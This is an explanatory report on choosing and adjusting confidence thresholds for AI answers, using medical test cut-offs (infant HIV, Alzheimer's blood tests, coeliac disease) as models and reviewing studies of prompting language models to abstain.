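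To deal with weak signals, American guidelines raised the threshold for a positive result to the equivalent of 5,000 copies of the virus per milliliter. South Africa added an indeterminate range. To help the World Health Organization (WHO) decide where such a range should begin, researchers pooled 2,077 results from Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Uganda, all from one type of Roche test. In every case, the first test had detected some virus and the laboratory had then tested a new sample. The researchers could therefore count, for each possible cut-off, how many infected babies it would label indeterminate and how many uninfected babies it would still label positive.

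If the indeterminate range started at 30 cycles, the laboratory would hold back 98 percent of the false positive results, but also the results of 24 percent of the infected babies. If it started at 33 cycles, the laboratory would hold back results for about 8 percent of the infected babies, and about 7 percent of the uninfected ones would still start treatment. Vojnov and colleagues considered 33 cycles the best trade-off.

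Because the two percentages refer to groups of very different sizes, they are easier to compare as numbers of babies. A review of 32 studies found that 16.5 percent of the results with detected virus were indeterminate. In the one study that reported what happened to these babies, 76 percent tested negative on retesting. Multiplying the two figures suggests that about 12.5 percent of babies with detected virus are uninfected. Out of 1,000 such babies, the cut-offs would then have these effects:

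| Range starts at | Infected babies held back | Uninfected babies treated |
|---|---|---|
| No range | 0 | 125 |
| 33 cycles | 70 | 9 |
| 30 cycles | 210 | 3 |

Introducing the indeterminate range at 33 cycles spares 116 babies unnecessary treatment but delays treatment for 70 who need it. Widening the range to 30 cycles would spare about 6 more babies unnecessary treatment and delay treatment for another 140 who need it. Widening it is worthwhile only if treating an uninfected baby is more than 20 times as bad as delaying treatment for an infected one, and few doctors would accept that.

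The 76 percent is the least reliable number in this calculation. Haeri Mazanderani and Sherman cite studies of babies tested at birth in which about half of those with an indeterminate result were infected. Babies infected shortly before birth may not have much virus yet, which could explain part of the difference. If half is closer to the truth, the range spares fewer babies than the table suggests, and a clinic that treated "indeterminate" as "probably negative" would be wrong about half the time. The figures for infected babies may also vary between places. In *Viral load assay performs comparably to early infant diagnosis assay*, a study of 95 infected babies in Mozambique, about 15 percent had a cycle threshold above 30, compared with 24 percent in the pooled data.

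Before calling the mother and baby back, the laboratory should retest the rest of the blood sample. Vojnov and colleagues cite a study in which this settled more than 95 percent of indeterminate results. Repeating a valid test usually gives a similar score, but the repeat helps here because many weak false positives come from accidents, such as trace contamination, that are unlikely to happen twice. If the repeat detects the virus again, even weakly, the baby is probably infected. Haeri Mazanderani and Sherman report advice to count such results as positive and to reserve "indeterminate" for results the laboratory can't reproduce. Sampling a language model twice is less informative because the model often repeats its mistakes.

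WHO's *Consolidated guidelines on differentiated HIV testing services* (2024) kept the indeterminate range as a strong recommendation, based on moderate-certainty evidence. For a clearly positive result, WHO tells clinics to start treatment without delay and retest at the same time. If the second test is negative, they should do a third before stopping treatment. ASLM also wants every positive confirmed, ideally with a new sample. Because babies on both sides of the cut-off get another test, the cut-off determines only whether treatment starts before or after that test, which makes an imperfect cut-off much less dangerous.

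The value of 33 applies to one manufacturer's test. Other machines count cycles differently, and Vojnov and colleagues want each manufacturer to build the right range into its software. A team that changes its language model likewise has to draw its cut-offs again from labelled cases.

### Cut-offs from required predictive values

Users of an AI system mostly want to know how often the answers they see are right, and TG-ROC can't guarantee that rate. Suppose a team releases only drafts that score above a cut-off, and 95 percent of wrong drafts score below it. If 190 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, about 10 of them get through. Those 10 make up 2 percent of the released answers if the system releases 500, but 10 percent if it releases only 100.

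*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, SA-ROC (for "safety-aware"), that sets the cut-offs from the accuracy a hospital requires. The hospital chooses what share of positive results and what share of negative results must be right. Software then tries every score in a set of labelled cases as a cut-off. The upper cut-off is the lowest score at which the cases at or above it meet the requirement for positive results, and the lower cut-off is the highest score at which the cases below it meet the requirement for negative results. A doctor reviews the cases in between. Because the software counts only the cases that get a result, the labelled data meet both requirements, unlike in Landsheer's grey zone example, although each requirement still applies only to the average across those cases.

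The hospital can also fix one requirement and the number of cases its doctors have time to review, then let the software find the best value for the other requirement. Earlier, *The Fuzzy ROC* (Parmigiani, 2019) proposed plotting the range of sensitivity and specificity that different grey zones would produce, so that people could compare many zones at once.

Kim and colleagues tried SA-ROC on two commercial AI systems that look for breast cancer. Both systems scored the same 1,000 mammograms, of which 400 showed cancer. The first had the higher AUROC, 0.928 compared with 0.882. But when the researchers required that no cancer be ruled out, the first system could clear 167 women without a radiologist and the second could clear 290, a difference of 123 (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 150). With requirements below 95 percent, the first system left fewer cases for review than the second.

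This reversal can happen because AUROC summarizes how well a system ranks all pairs of cases, while the cut-off for ruling out women without missing any cancer depends entirely on the lowest-scoring cancer. A single tumor that the first system scored very low is enough to put its cut-off near the bottom of the scale. Similarly, the language model with the best average ranking may give one wrong answer a confidence of 99 percent. A team that wants almost no errors would then do better with a model that ranks slightly worse but never gives a wrong answer such high confidence.

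For the same reason, the zero missed cancers are weak evidence of safety. The software placed each cut-off just below the lowest-scoring cancer in the data, so no cancer in the data could fall below it. If new patients resemble the old ones, the chance that a new cancer scores lower than all 400 earlier ones is 1 in 401. Another 400 cancers would then include about one miss on average, and the data can't rule out three (the upper 95 percent bound is 0.75 percent of cancers). Kim and colleagues warn that such strict cut-offs depend on a few extreme scores. The cut-offs also move in ordinary screening, where far fewer than 40 percent of women have cancer. The next section explains how to correct for that.

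Clearing cases automatically also changes what the human reviewer contributes. In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) study an AI system that clears some mammograms and leaves the rest to a radiologist. They prove that, with the accuracy of each held fixed, the combination does better the more the two agree about women with cancer and the less they agree about women without it. Results on three sets of real mammograms fit the theory. If the AI clears a woman whose cancer the radiologist would have missed, her result is the same as it would have been without the AI. If it clears a healthy woman whom the radiologist would have called back, she is spared a false alarm. When the AI instead sends its high scores straight to a positive result, the effects of agreement are reversed.

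This applies directly to model answers. Suppose a reviewer who checks 1,000 drafts would catch 40 of the 50 wrong ones, and the team wants to release 600 high-confidence drafts unreviewed, 6 of which are wrong. Users still see 10 errors if the reviewer would have missed all 6, but 16 if the reviewer would have caught them. The team can't tell which from the confidence scores, so it has to let the reviewer check a sample of high-confidence drafts and count the errors found.

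### How many labelled answers a promise needs

Suppose the hospital wants to promise that at most 1 percent of the doses its assistant releases are wrong. The team picks a cut-off, grades 100 released answers and finds no errors. This result is encouraging but is weak evidence that the cut-off meets the target, because an assistant whose released answers are wrong 2 percent of the time would still have a 13 percent chance of showing no errors in 100 answers.

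A confidence bound shows how large the test has to be. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n answers is (1 − e)^n. To be 95 percent confident that e is below 1 percent, the team needs 0.99^n to be at most 0.05, which requires 299 answers without an error. After n answers without errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. To promise an error rate below 5 percent, the team needs 59 error-free answers, and to promise one below 0.1 percent, it needs 2,995.

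Only released answers count towards these totals. If the assistant releases half its drafts, the team has to collect about 600 questions but grade only the 299 or so answers that the assistant would release. Each promise also needs its own total, so separate promises for insulin, blood thinners and antibiotics require 299 error-free answers for each.

Demanding no errors at all would reject many good systems. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5 percent is twice as good as the hospital's promise, but it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 answers without a mistake. A larger test can allow a few errors and still support the same promise:

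| Errors allowed | Released answers to grade | Chance that an assistant with a 0.5% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% |

The team has to choose a row before it starts grading. If it begins with 299 answers, finds an error, and keeps adding answers until the error rate looks low enough, it gives a bad assistant several chances to pass, and the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds.

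These calculations also assume that the team didn't use the test answers to choose the cut-off. Suppose it tries 20 combinations of prompt and cut-off, each of which releases 100 answers and has a true error rate of 3 percent. Any one combination has about a 5 percent chance of showing no errors. If the results were independent, there would be a 62 percent chance that at least one of the 20 showed no errors. The team would pick that one and report an error rate of zero. In practice the combinations share many of the same questions, so the chance is lower, but picking the best result still biases the reported error rate downward.

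The remedy is to choose the cut-off on one set of labelled answers, write it down, and test it on another. Biswas, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, says in *Diagnostic devices with intermediate/gray zone output* that developers of medical devices must likewise fix their cut-offs before the study that measures how well the test performs. One of the paper's examples is a pressure measurement that shows whether a narrowed heart artery needs treatment. Doctors treat at 0.85 or below and leave the artery alone at 0.94 or above. In between, they give the patient a drug and make a second, more laborious measurement.

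Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, used old cases to set the cut-offs for an AI system that examines breast tissue, then applied those cut-offs to new cases at three hospitals. Among biopsies taken before surgery, the system cleared 76.9 percent of the benign cases without a pathologist, and 95.3 percent of the cases it cleared were benign. For tissue examined during surgery, the figures were 70.1 and 97.3 percent. Xu and colleagues describe these exclusions as safe, but about one in 21 of the biopsies that the system cleared was malignant. Testing on new cases gave them a realistic estimate of the error rate, but whether that rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed cancer causes.

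If an assistant fails its test, the team can raise the cut-off, but it then needs fresh answers for the retest because the old ones influenced the choice of the new cut-off. The answers should also be as varied as the questions users ask. If 299 graded doses cover only 30 drugs, and the assistant's errors come from misunderstanding particular drugs, the test provides much less information than 299 independent answers would.

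With a promise as strict as 1 percent, grading mistakes can decide whether an assistant passes. A grader who wrongly marks 1 in 100 correct answers as errors would fail a perfect assistant 95 percent of the time in the test of 299. A pharmacist can fix this with little work by rechecking every answer marked wrong. Missed errors are harder to notice. If the grader overlooks half of the real errors, an assistant that is wrong 2 percent of the time will appear to be wrong 1 percent of the time, so the team also needs a second person to regrade a random sample of the answers marked right.

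## Adjust the thresholds to the population and the mix of questions

A hospital that has graded 299 of its assistant's released doses without finding an error can make a promise about the error rate on similar questions. If it then starts using the assistant in the children's ward, a different share of the drafts may be wrong, and the same cut-off would then let through a different share of errors. Laboratories have this problem whenever they use a test developed on other patients. Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease are a good recent example, because researchers have tried the same cut-offs on several groups of patients.

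### One blood test in five groups of patients

People with Alzheimer's disease have deposits of a protein called amyloid in their brains. Doctors have needed a brain scan or a sample of spinal fluid to confirm this. A less invasive option is a blood test for p-tau217, a form of the protein tau that is more common in the blood of people with amyloid. Palmqvist, Warmenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Plasma phospho-tau217 for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis in primary and secondary care*, measured it in 1,767 people with cognitive symptoms. Four groups came from specialist clinics in Malmö, Gothenburg, Barcelona and Brescia, and a fifth from primary care in Sweden. For nearly all of them, a spinal fluid test determined whether they had the disease.

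The researchers set their cut-offs in Malmö and applied them unchanged to the other groups. A single cut-off of 0.27 picograms per milliliter classified 89 to 91 percent of the specialist clinics' patients correctly, but only 85 percent of those in primary care. The researchers also tried two cut-offs, 0.22 and 0.34, chosen to give 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity in Malmö. With these, 12 to 17 percent of patients got an intermediate result, and accuracy among the rest rose to between 92 and 94 percent in every group. For 1,000 primary care patients, using two cut-offs instead of one reduces wrong results from about 150 to 67 and sends 160 people for another test.

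Predictive values were less consistent. With two cut-offs, positive and negative results were right at least 90 percent of the time everywhere except in Brescia, where a negative result was right only 84 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 75 to 92). In Brescia 71 percent of the patients had the disease, compared with 45 percent in Malmö. With Brescia's error rates and Malmö's prevalence, a negative result would have been right about 94 percent of the time. The higher prevalence in Brescia could therefore explain the lower figure even if the blood test worked equally well there, because a larger share of the patients were ill and could be missed.

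Age and kidney disease caused a different problem. Older people with Alzheimer's disease had less p-tau217 than younger ones, and older people without it had more, so the two older groups' scores overlapped more. With a single cut-off, accuracy was 91 percent in patients under 73 and 83 percent in those aged 80 or over. With two cut-offs, the difference in accuracy was no longer significant, but 19 to 20 percent of older patients and those with kidney disease got an intermediate result. The intermediate range reduced wrong results in these patients but led to more spinal taps and scans.

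Dakterzada, López-Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Plasma Phosphorylated tau-217 in Patients*, recommend that each clinic set its own cut-offs because the prevalence of amyloid varies with age, symptoms and genes. Using the same brand of test on 276 patients in Lleida, Spain, they found cut-offs of 0.156 and 0.385, with 27 percent of patients in between. When they raised the required sensitivity and specificity from 95 to 97.5 percent, the upper cut-off rose to 0.841 and the share in between to 61 percent. Only 99 of the patients had no amyloid, so that upper cut-off depended on the two or three of them with the highest scores. A clinic with so little data may do better to use cut-offs from a larger study and recalculate what each result means for its own patients.

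Borrowing a threshold is riskier when the population is very different. In *Diagnostic performance of an automated plasma p-tau217 chemiluminescent assay*, nearly 70 percent of the patients at a Chinese memory clinic had amyloid, and the researchers advise adjusting the threshold before using the test to screen the general public. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to when a threshold needs adjusting. In *Prospective evaluation of plasma pTau217 stability for the detection of Alzheimer's disease*, the calculated accuracy stays above 90 percent at any prevalence from 20 to 60 percent, but positive results become less reliable as prevalence falls and negative results become less reliable as it rises.

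### What the middle result means in the tests on sale

In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first blood test for amyloid, Fujirebio's Lumipulse, which divides the level of p-tau217 by that of a form of amyloid. By late August 2026 the FDA had cleared four blood tests, according to the Alzheimer's Association (2026). Roche's pTau181 test is for ruling amyloid out. The other three have a middle category, but its meaning varies. The table compares Lumipulse with C2N's PrecivityAD2. It uses the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for Lumipulse and the results that the FDA (2026) published when it cleared PrecivityAD2.

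| | Lumipulse (499 people) | PrecivityAD2 (1,142 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Had amyloid | 51% | 53% |
| Had amyloid after a positive result | 92% | 98% |
| Name of the middle result | Indeterminate | Likely positive |
| Got the middle result | 20% | 17% |
| Had amyloid after the middle result | 50% | 77% |
| Had amyloid after a negative result | 3% | 7% |

After an indeterminate Lumipulse result, the chance that the patient has amyloid is still about 50 percent, the same as before the test. A "likely positive" result on PrecivityAD2 is about three times as common in people with amyloid as in people without it, so it is evidence of amyloid. But the name is accurate only where amyloid is fairly common. If 10 percent of those tested had amyloid, and the test were just as accurate, three in four "likely positive" results would be false. PrecivityAD2 is the first of these tests cleared for patients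 as young as 40, and in the study only 20 of the 96 people under 60 had amyloid. Seven of the 96 got a "likely positive" result, and three of those seven had amyloid.

The FDA limits both tests to people with symptoms. In its Lumipulse announcement, it also restricts that test to specialist settings and warns that a false positive could lead to unnecessary treatment. The restriction makes sense because, at a prevalence of 10 percent, a positive Lumipulse result would be right about 54 percent of the time instead of 92 percent.

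The third test with a middle category is Roche's Elecsys pTau217. Meglio (2026) reports in *FDA Clears Roche's Single-Biomarker Elecsys pTau217 Blood Test for Alzheimer Disease* that it has the same two cut-offs in primary and specialty care. That is convenient for laboratories, but a family doctor still can't assume that a positive result is as reliable for her patients as for those at a memory clinic.

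### Publishing the range in which a promise holds

*Antibodies in the Diagnosis of Coeliac Disease* (Wolf, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2014) shows a better way to report a test. The researchers wanted to know when a blood test could spare children a biopsy for coeliac disease, in which gluten damages the gut. They measured antibodies in 1,071 children whose biopsies had already shown whether they had the disease. To count as reliable, positive and negative results each had to be right more than 95 percent of the time, with the lower confidence bound on each figure above 90 percent. The researchers then calculated the prevalences at which the test met these conditions.

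The main antibody test had a sensitivity and specificity of about 97 percent at the manufacturer's single cut-off, but it was reliable only where 35 to 64 percent of the children tested had the disease. At a prevalence of 10 percent, one in five positive results would be false.

The researchers then required ten times the manufacturer's limit for a positive result and sent children between the two levels, only about 5 percent of the total, for a biopsy. False positives dropped from 19 to 2, and the reliable range widened to 9 to 64 percent. The upper end of the range didn't move because it depends on negative results, and the rule for those hadn't changed. These figures leave out children known to lack IgA, the class of antibody that the test measures. For all the children, a version that combined two antibodies was reliable from 9 to 57 percent.

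A doctor can compare this range with the prevalence in her own clinic. Wolf and colleagues cite prevalences of 39 to 92 percent in specialized clinics, 3 to 10 percent in children whose symptoms suggest the disease but who have had no antibody test, and 0.14 to 5.5 percent in mass screening. Many of the children in the middle group are therefore below the range or only just inside it. At a prevalence of 1 percent, about a quarter of positive results would be false even with the stricter rule. The range applies only to the test kit in the study, and only if sensitivity and specificity are the same at every prevalence.

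### The same range for an error detector

The same arithmetic applies to a program that flags a model's wrong answers. Suppose the program has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, so it flags 80 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers from a model that is often wrong and 1,000 from a model that is rarely wrong.

| | 30% of answers wrong | 2% of answers wrong |
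|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 240 | 16 |
| Right answers flagged | 70 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 77% | 14% |
| Wrong answers released | 60 | 4 |
| Share of released answers that are wrong | 8.7% | 0.5% |

After a team switches to a much better model, the detector works exactly as before, but six of every seven flags are now false, so the team may wrongly conclude that the detector has broken. The right response to a flag may have changed, however, because a flagged answer now has an 86 percent chance of being right. If the error penalty L is 3, the answer threshold is 75 percent, so the team should release flagged answers along with the rest. If L is 9, the threshold is 90 percent, so the team should keep withholding them.

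The team can publish a range, as Wolf and colleagues did. Suppose the team promises that at least half of the flags are right and that at most 5 percent of the released answers are wrong. The first promise holds when more than 11 percent of the model's answers are wrong, and the second when fewer than 19 percent are. If the error rate is outside this range, the team has to break one promise or change the detector's cut-off.

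Even this range may be too wide, because it treats the measured sensitivity as exact. If the team measured it on only 50 wrong answers and the detector caught 40, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 66 percent. At that sensitivity, the team couldn't keep both promises at any error rate. Wolf and colleagues avoided this mistake by including the lower confidence bound in their conditions.

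### Correcting a confidence score for a new base rate

A confidence score that has been calibrated on one set of questions includes that set's base rate of right answers. Suppose a score of 90 percent comes from questions of which the model got 80 percent right, and the team now has questions of which it gets only 50 percent right. The correction is easiest in odds, where a probability p becomes p/(1 − p):

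corrected odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

The old score has odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The base-rate odds were 0.8/0.2, or 4, and are now 0.5/0.5, or 1. The corrected odds are 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 69 percent. The correction assumes that such a score is still 2.25 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones.

The team can also leave the scores alone and move the cut-offs. To release only drafts with at least a 90 percent chance of being right, it must now require an old score of at least 97.3 percent. For the dosing assistant with a second program as a check, the lower cut-off would rise from 54 to about 82 percent and the upper one from 98 to about 99.5 percent.

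The correction can also raise a score. If a better model gets 95 percent of the questions right, a draft with an old score of 66 percent has a 90 percent chance of being right. A team that kept its cut-off at 90 percent on the old scores would withhold many good answers.

### Three ways for accuracy to fall

The correction assumes what statisticians call label shift, meaning that the proportion of right to wrong answers changes but the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. Accuracy can also drop from 80 to 50 percent in ways that violate this assumption.

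Suppose a model gives each draft either a high or a low score. On the old questions, 800 of 1,000 drafts scored high, and 90 percent of those were right. Of the 200 that scored low, 40 percent were right. The table shows three sets of 1,000 new questions, and the model gets half the questions right in each set.

| What changed | Drafts scoring high | High-scoring drafts that are right | Low-scoring drafts that are right |
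|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proportion of right to wrong answers | 650 | 69% | 14% |
| More hard questions, which the score recognizes | 200 | 90% | 40% |
| A new kind of question, with confident mistakes | 850 | 53% | 33% |

In the first row, the correction gives exactly the right result. In the second row, users ask more of the hard questions that the model already scored low. An answer with a high score still has a 90 percent chance of being correct, so no correction is needed. Applying it would count the difficulty twice and withhold good answers.

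The third row shows the dangerous case. Suppose the new questions are about recently approved drugs, and the model confuses them with older drugs that have similar names, so it gives high scores to 80 percent of its wrong answers, up from 40 percent. The corrected estimate of 69 percent is closer to the truth than the old 90 percent, but the true figure is 53 percent. Raising the cut-off may not help much, because the score now barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

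The team can't distinguish these cases by the overall error rate, which is 50 percent in all of them. The share of drafts that score high can help, and the team can measure it without grading anything. If the correction's assumption held, that share would be 65 percent. If it is far from that, the team has to grade high-scoring and low-scoring drafts separately.

The Alzheimer's tests show that the assumption often fails in medicine. A "likely positive" result on PrecivityAD2 should be correct much less often in people who have noticed a decline but still score normally on cognitive tests, because few of them have amyloid. The table compares the correction's predictions, based on the study's overall results, with the actual results in each group.

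| Group | Prevalence of amyloid | Predicted share with amyloid after "likely positive" | Observed share (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed decline only | 24% | 49% | 68% (51 to 81) |
| Mild impairment | 54% | 78% | 80% (71 to 86) |
| Dementia | 70% | 88% | 78% (66 to 87) |

The result raised the probability of amyloid more than predicted in the first group and less than predicted in the last. In people with dementia, the probability rose only from 70 to 78 percent. One reason is that most people with both dementia and amyloid scored high enough to test positive, leaving fewer of them in the middle category. The groups are small, but the pattern is closer to the table's second row, where a score keeps roughly the same meaning, than to its first.

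Results from an early version of Roche's test show why accuracy can shift between populations. Hibar, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Elecsys pTau217 plasma immunoassay detection of amyloid pathology in clinical cohorts*, applied one cut-off for ruling out amyloid to 2,148 people. Its specificity was 51 percent in people without cognitive impairment but 29 percent in people with it. Impaired people had higher levels of p-tau217 on average whether or not they had amyloid, so fewer of those without amyloid scored below the cut-off. Sensitivity was higher in the impaired group, at 99 percent compared with 96 percent. Someone who adjusted the unimpaired group's results only for prevalence would have predicted that 81 percent of negative results in the impaired group were right, when in fact more than 90 percent were. In other cases, a shift in the scores can make such a prediction too high.

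For some children tested for coeliac disease, no cut-off helps. Those who lack IgA score close to zero on the main antibody test however ill they are. When Wolf and colleagues included the 27 children with this deficiency, the upper end of the main test's reliable range fell from 64 to 36 percent. Adding the second antibody, from another class, raised it to 57 percent. A model that makes confident mistakes about new drugs likewise needs a different check, such as a search of an up-to-date drug reference.

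### Subjects, languages and users

A language model's base rate of right answers can differ a lot between subjects. GPT-5.6-sol was right 97 percent of the time on Sánchez's charts and 83 percent of the time on financial documents. If the two sets differed only in the proportion of right answers, a calibrated score of 98 percent on the charts would mean about 88 percent on the documents. That assumption is unsafe across subjects, because the scores of Cacioli's four small models were less informative in science and technology, and recalibration can't fix that.

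Giving a model better sources can also change its scores. Search results made Wind and colleagues' models more accurate, but also more consistent in their dangerous errors. More of those errors would probably already have passed a fixed cut-off on agreement between samples, yet a base-rate correction would have raised every confidence score.

When an assistant answers in several languages, the main risk is that an average hides poor results in a minority language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant gives 1,000 drafts a score of 90 percent, and 900 of them are right. The score looks perfectly calibrated. But 92 percent of the 900 English drafts are right, and only 72 percent of the 100 Māori drafts. With an error penalty of 9, each English draft gains 0.2 on average and each Māori draft loses 1.8. The total gains and losses cancel out exactly, so the overall figures show no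 problem. The team has to calibrate the score for each language separately, or withhold Māori answers until it has enough graded ones to do so.

Users also differ in how much they tell the model. Doctors who test an assistant tend to include the facts that matter, but patients may not know which facts those are. When Machcha and colleagues left out the key fact, GPT-4.1 became less accurate and its prediction sets grew, so a score based on set size would already reflect part of the difference between the two groups. A team that applied the full base-rate correction to that score could correct for the missing fact twice.

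Even when a score is well calibrated, a single threshold can leave some groups without answers more often than others, just as Palmqvist and colleagues' cut-offs produced more intermediate results in older patients.

### From a new population to a new cut-off

Before using an assistant in a new setting, a team should estimate the local error rate from a random sample of all drafts, including any the current cut-off would withhold. A team that grades only released answers will underestimate the error rate. In the first row of the earlier table, 69 percent of high-scoring drafts are right, compared with only 50 percent of all drafts.

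A sample of 200 drafts is enough for a rough correction. If half of them are right, the true share is probably between 43 and 57 percent, and the corrected value of an old 90 percent score is between about 63 and 75 percent. If the answer threshold is 90 percent, this range is precise enough to show the old cut-off is too low. The team should also take separate samples for subjects, languages or groups of users that it expects to differ.

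After correcting the scores, the team should check them on new local drafts. Suppose it grades 100 drafts whose uncorrected score was 90 percent. If the assumption holds, about 69 should be right, and chance would rarely move the number below 60 or above 78. A result of 90 would suggest that the scores needed no correction, and 53 would suggest a new kind of mistake. In either case the team should discard the correction and recalibrate from local answers, as the veterinary clinic did, but with more than the clinic's 50 drafts. It can then set new cut-offs and test them on answers it hasn't used.

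The team should recalibrate at once after changes such as a new model version, a rewritten prompt, a change in the documents the model can search or the arrival of a new group of users. For slower changes, it should set a numerical trigger in advance. If it grades 100 randomly chosen released answers a month and expects 5 errors, it could recalibrate whenever it finds 10 or more. If the error rate stayed at 5 percent, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every three years. If the rate doubled to 10 percent, the team would have a 55 percent chance of noticing in the first month and an 80 percent chance within two. A smaller increase could go unnoticed for much longer, so a hospital that releases answers about drug doses needs a larger monthly sample.

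Between these checks, the team can roughly estimate the error rate from the detector's flags, without grading any answers. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the estimate is (f − 0.1)/0.7, where f is the share of all answers that the detector flags. If it flags 20 percent of answers, the estimated error rate is about 14 percent. The team's two promises hold while the share of flagged answers stays between about 18 and 23 percent, so the team can set an alarm at those limits. The alarm can miss confident mistakes of a new kind, because the detector may not flag them, so the team still has to grade its monthly sample.

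## Apply the threshold in the prompt, in training or outside the model

Once a team has set a threshold and adjusted it to its users' questions, it has to decide how to apply the threshold to every draft. Laboratories keep this step separate from the measurement. In infant HIV testing, for example, a fixed rule compares the cycle count with the cut-offs, so the same reading always gives the same result. A team with a language model can do the same by having separate software withhold low-scoring drafts. It can also write the threshold into the prompt and leave the decision to the model, or train the model to make the decision. Using the prompt takes the least work, but models follow it poorly.

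### Stating the scoring rule with the question

Most tests of language models give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little. They propose stating the scoring rule with each question, which they call an open rubric. For a threshold of 75 percent, the rubric can give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for an error, or it can give 1, 0.75 and 0. Both versions reward the same behavior, because subtracting 0.75 from each score in the second set and dividing by 0.25 gives the first.

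They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the stated threshold rose, from 0 to 50, then 75, then 90 percent. The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows average scores with one point deducted for each error.

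| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with the consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With no rule stated, the check lowered Gemini's ordinary accuracy from 71 to 61 percent, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have rejected it. But the check improved every model's score at every penalty when the rule was stated.

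At thresholds of 75 and 90 percent, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. The models adjusted in the right direction, but by far too little. All four date from 2025, and the researchers used default settings.

Models seem to follow a simple instruction more easily than a numerical threshold. GPT-5-mini left 63 percent of the questions unanswered when the prompt contained no rule. That share fell to 1.5 percent with an instruction to make its best guess because only correct answers counted.

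### Offering "I abstain" matters more than the threshold

A model can abstain more because the prompt mentions abstaining, regardless of the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested Kalai and colleagues' wording on smaller open models to separate this effect from that of the threshold. The main set was 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each version answered 500 short factual questions at thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 percent, with and without an extra line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain".

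At the 75 percent threshold, the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With the line, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the rate fell by 5.5 points, so the models answered slightly more often when errors were penalized more heavily.

One explanation for the first of these results is that, with the extra line, the models already abstained on 93 percent of questions at the 50 percent threshold, which left little room for an increase. But four other models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, abstained on between 38 and 66 percent of questions with the line, and raising the threshold increased their rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

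Small changes in wording had much larger effects. At the same 75 percent threshold and without the extra line, one paraphrase of the rule led to 35 percent abstention and another to 10 percent. A sentence that permitted abstaining but gave no threshold led to 55 percent abstention.

Moon also looked at individual questions. If a model's estimate of its chances of being right doesn't depend on the threshold, the model can't decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the models broke this rule on 13.5 percent of questions on average, and the worst version broke it on 40 percent.

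Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain these results. In another part of the study, the prompt gave the model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule, so the model only had to compare two numbers to decide whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models scored higher, 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.31 for Phi-4, but their decisions about their own answers still hardly changed with the threshold. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in their ten models, whose stated confidence stayed about the same whatever the penalty, which means the models had the same information each time but failed to act on it.

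None of Moon's models had more than 32 billion parameters, so the study is weak evidence about the leading commercial models. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, and so did the four that Kumaran and colleagues tested. Besides model size, the Kumaran experiment differed from Moon's in its prompt, which told each model to estimate its chance of being right before comparing it with the threshold, and in its use of multiple-choice questions. The wording of the prompt also mattered. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100 percent. A team that writes a single prompt and doesn't test it could easily end up with one that works as poorly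 as the first did for Gemma.

### Adding confidence and principles to the prompt

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to improve the prompt. They ask the model for a confidence score and tell it the payoffs, for example 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also give it five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If the model abstains, it must then give its best guess, so the researchers can see whether it withheld a right or wrong answer.

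With a plain prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97 percent of 14,267 questions from PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts, and 53 percent of those answers were wrong. With the full I-CALM prompt, it answered 56 percent, and 36 percent of those answers were wrong. It withheld 64 percent of the answers that would have been wrong and released 81 percent of those that were right.

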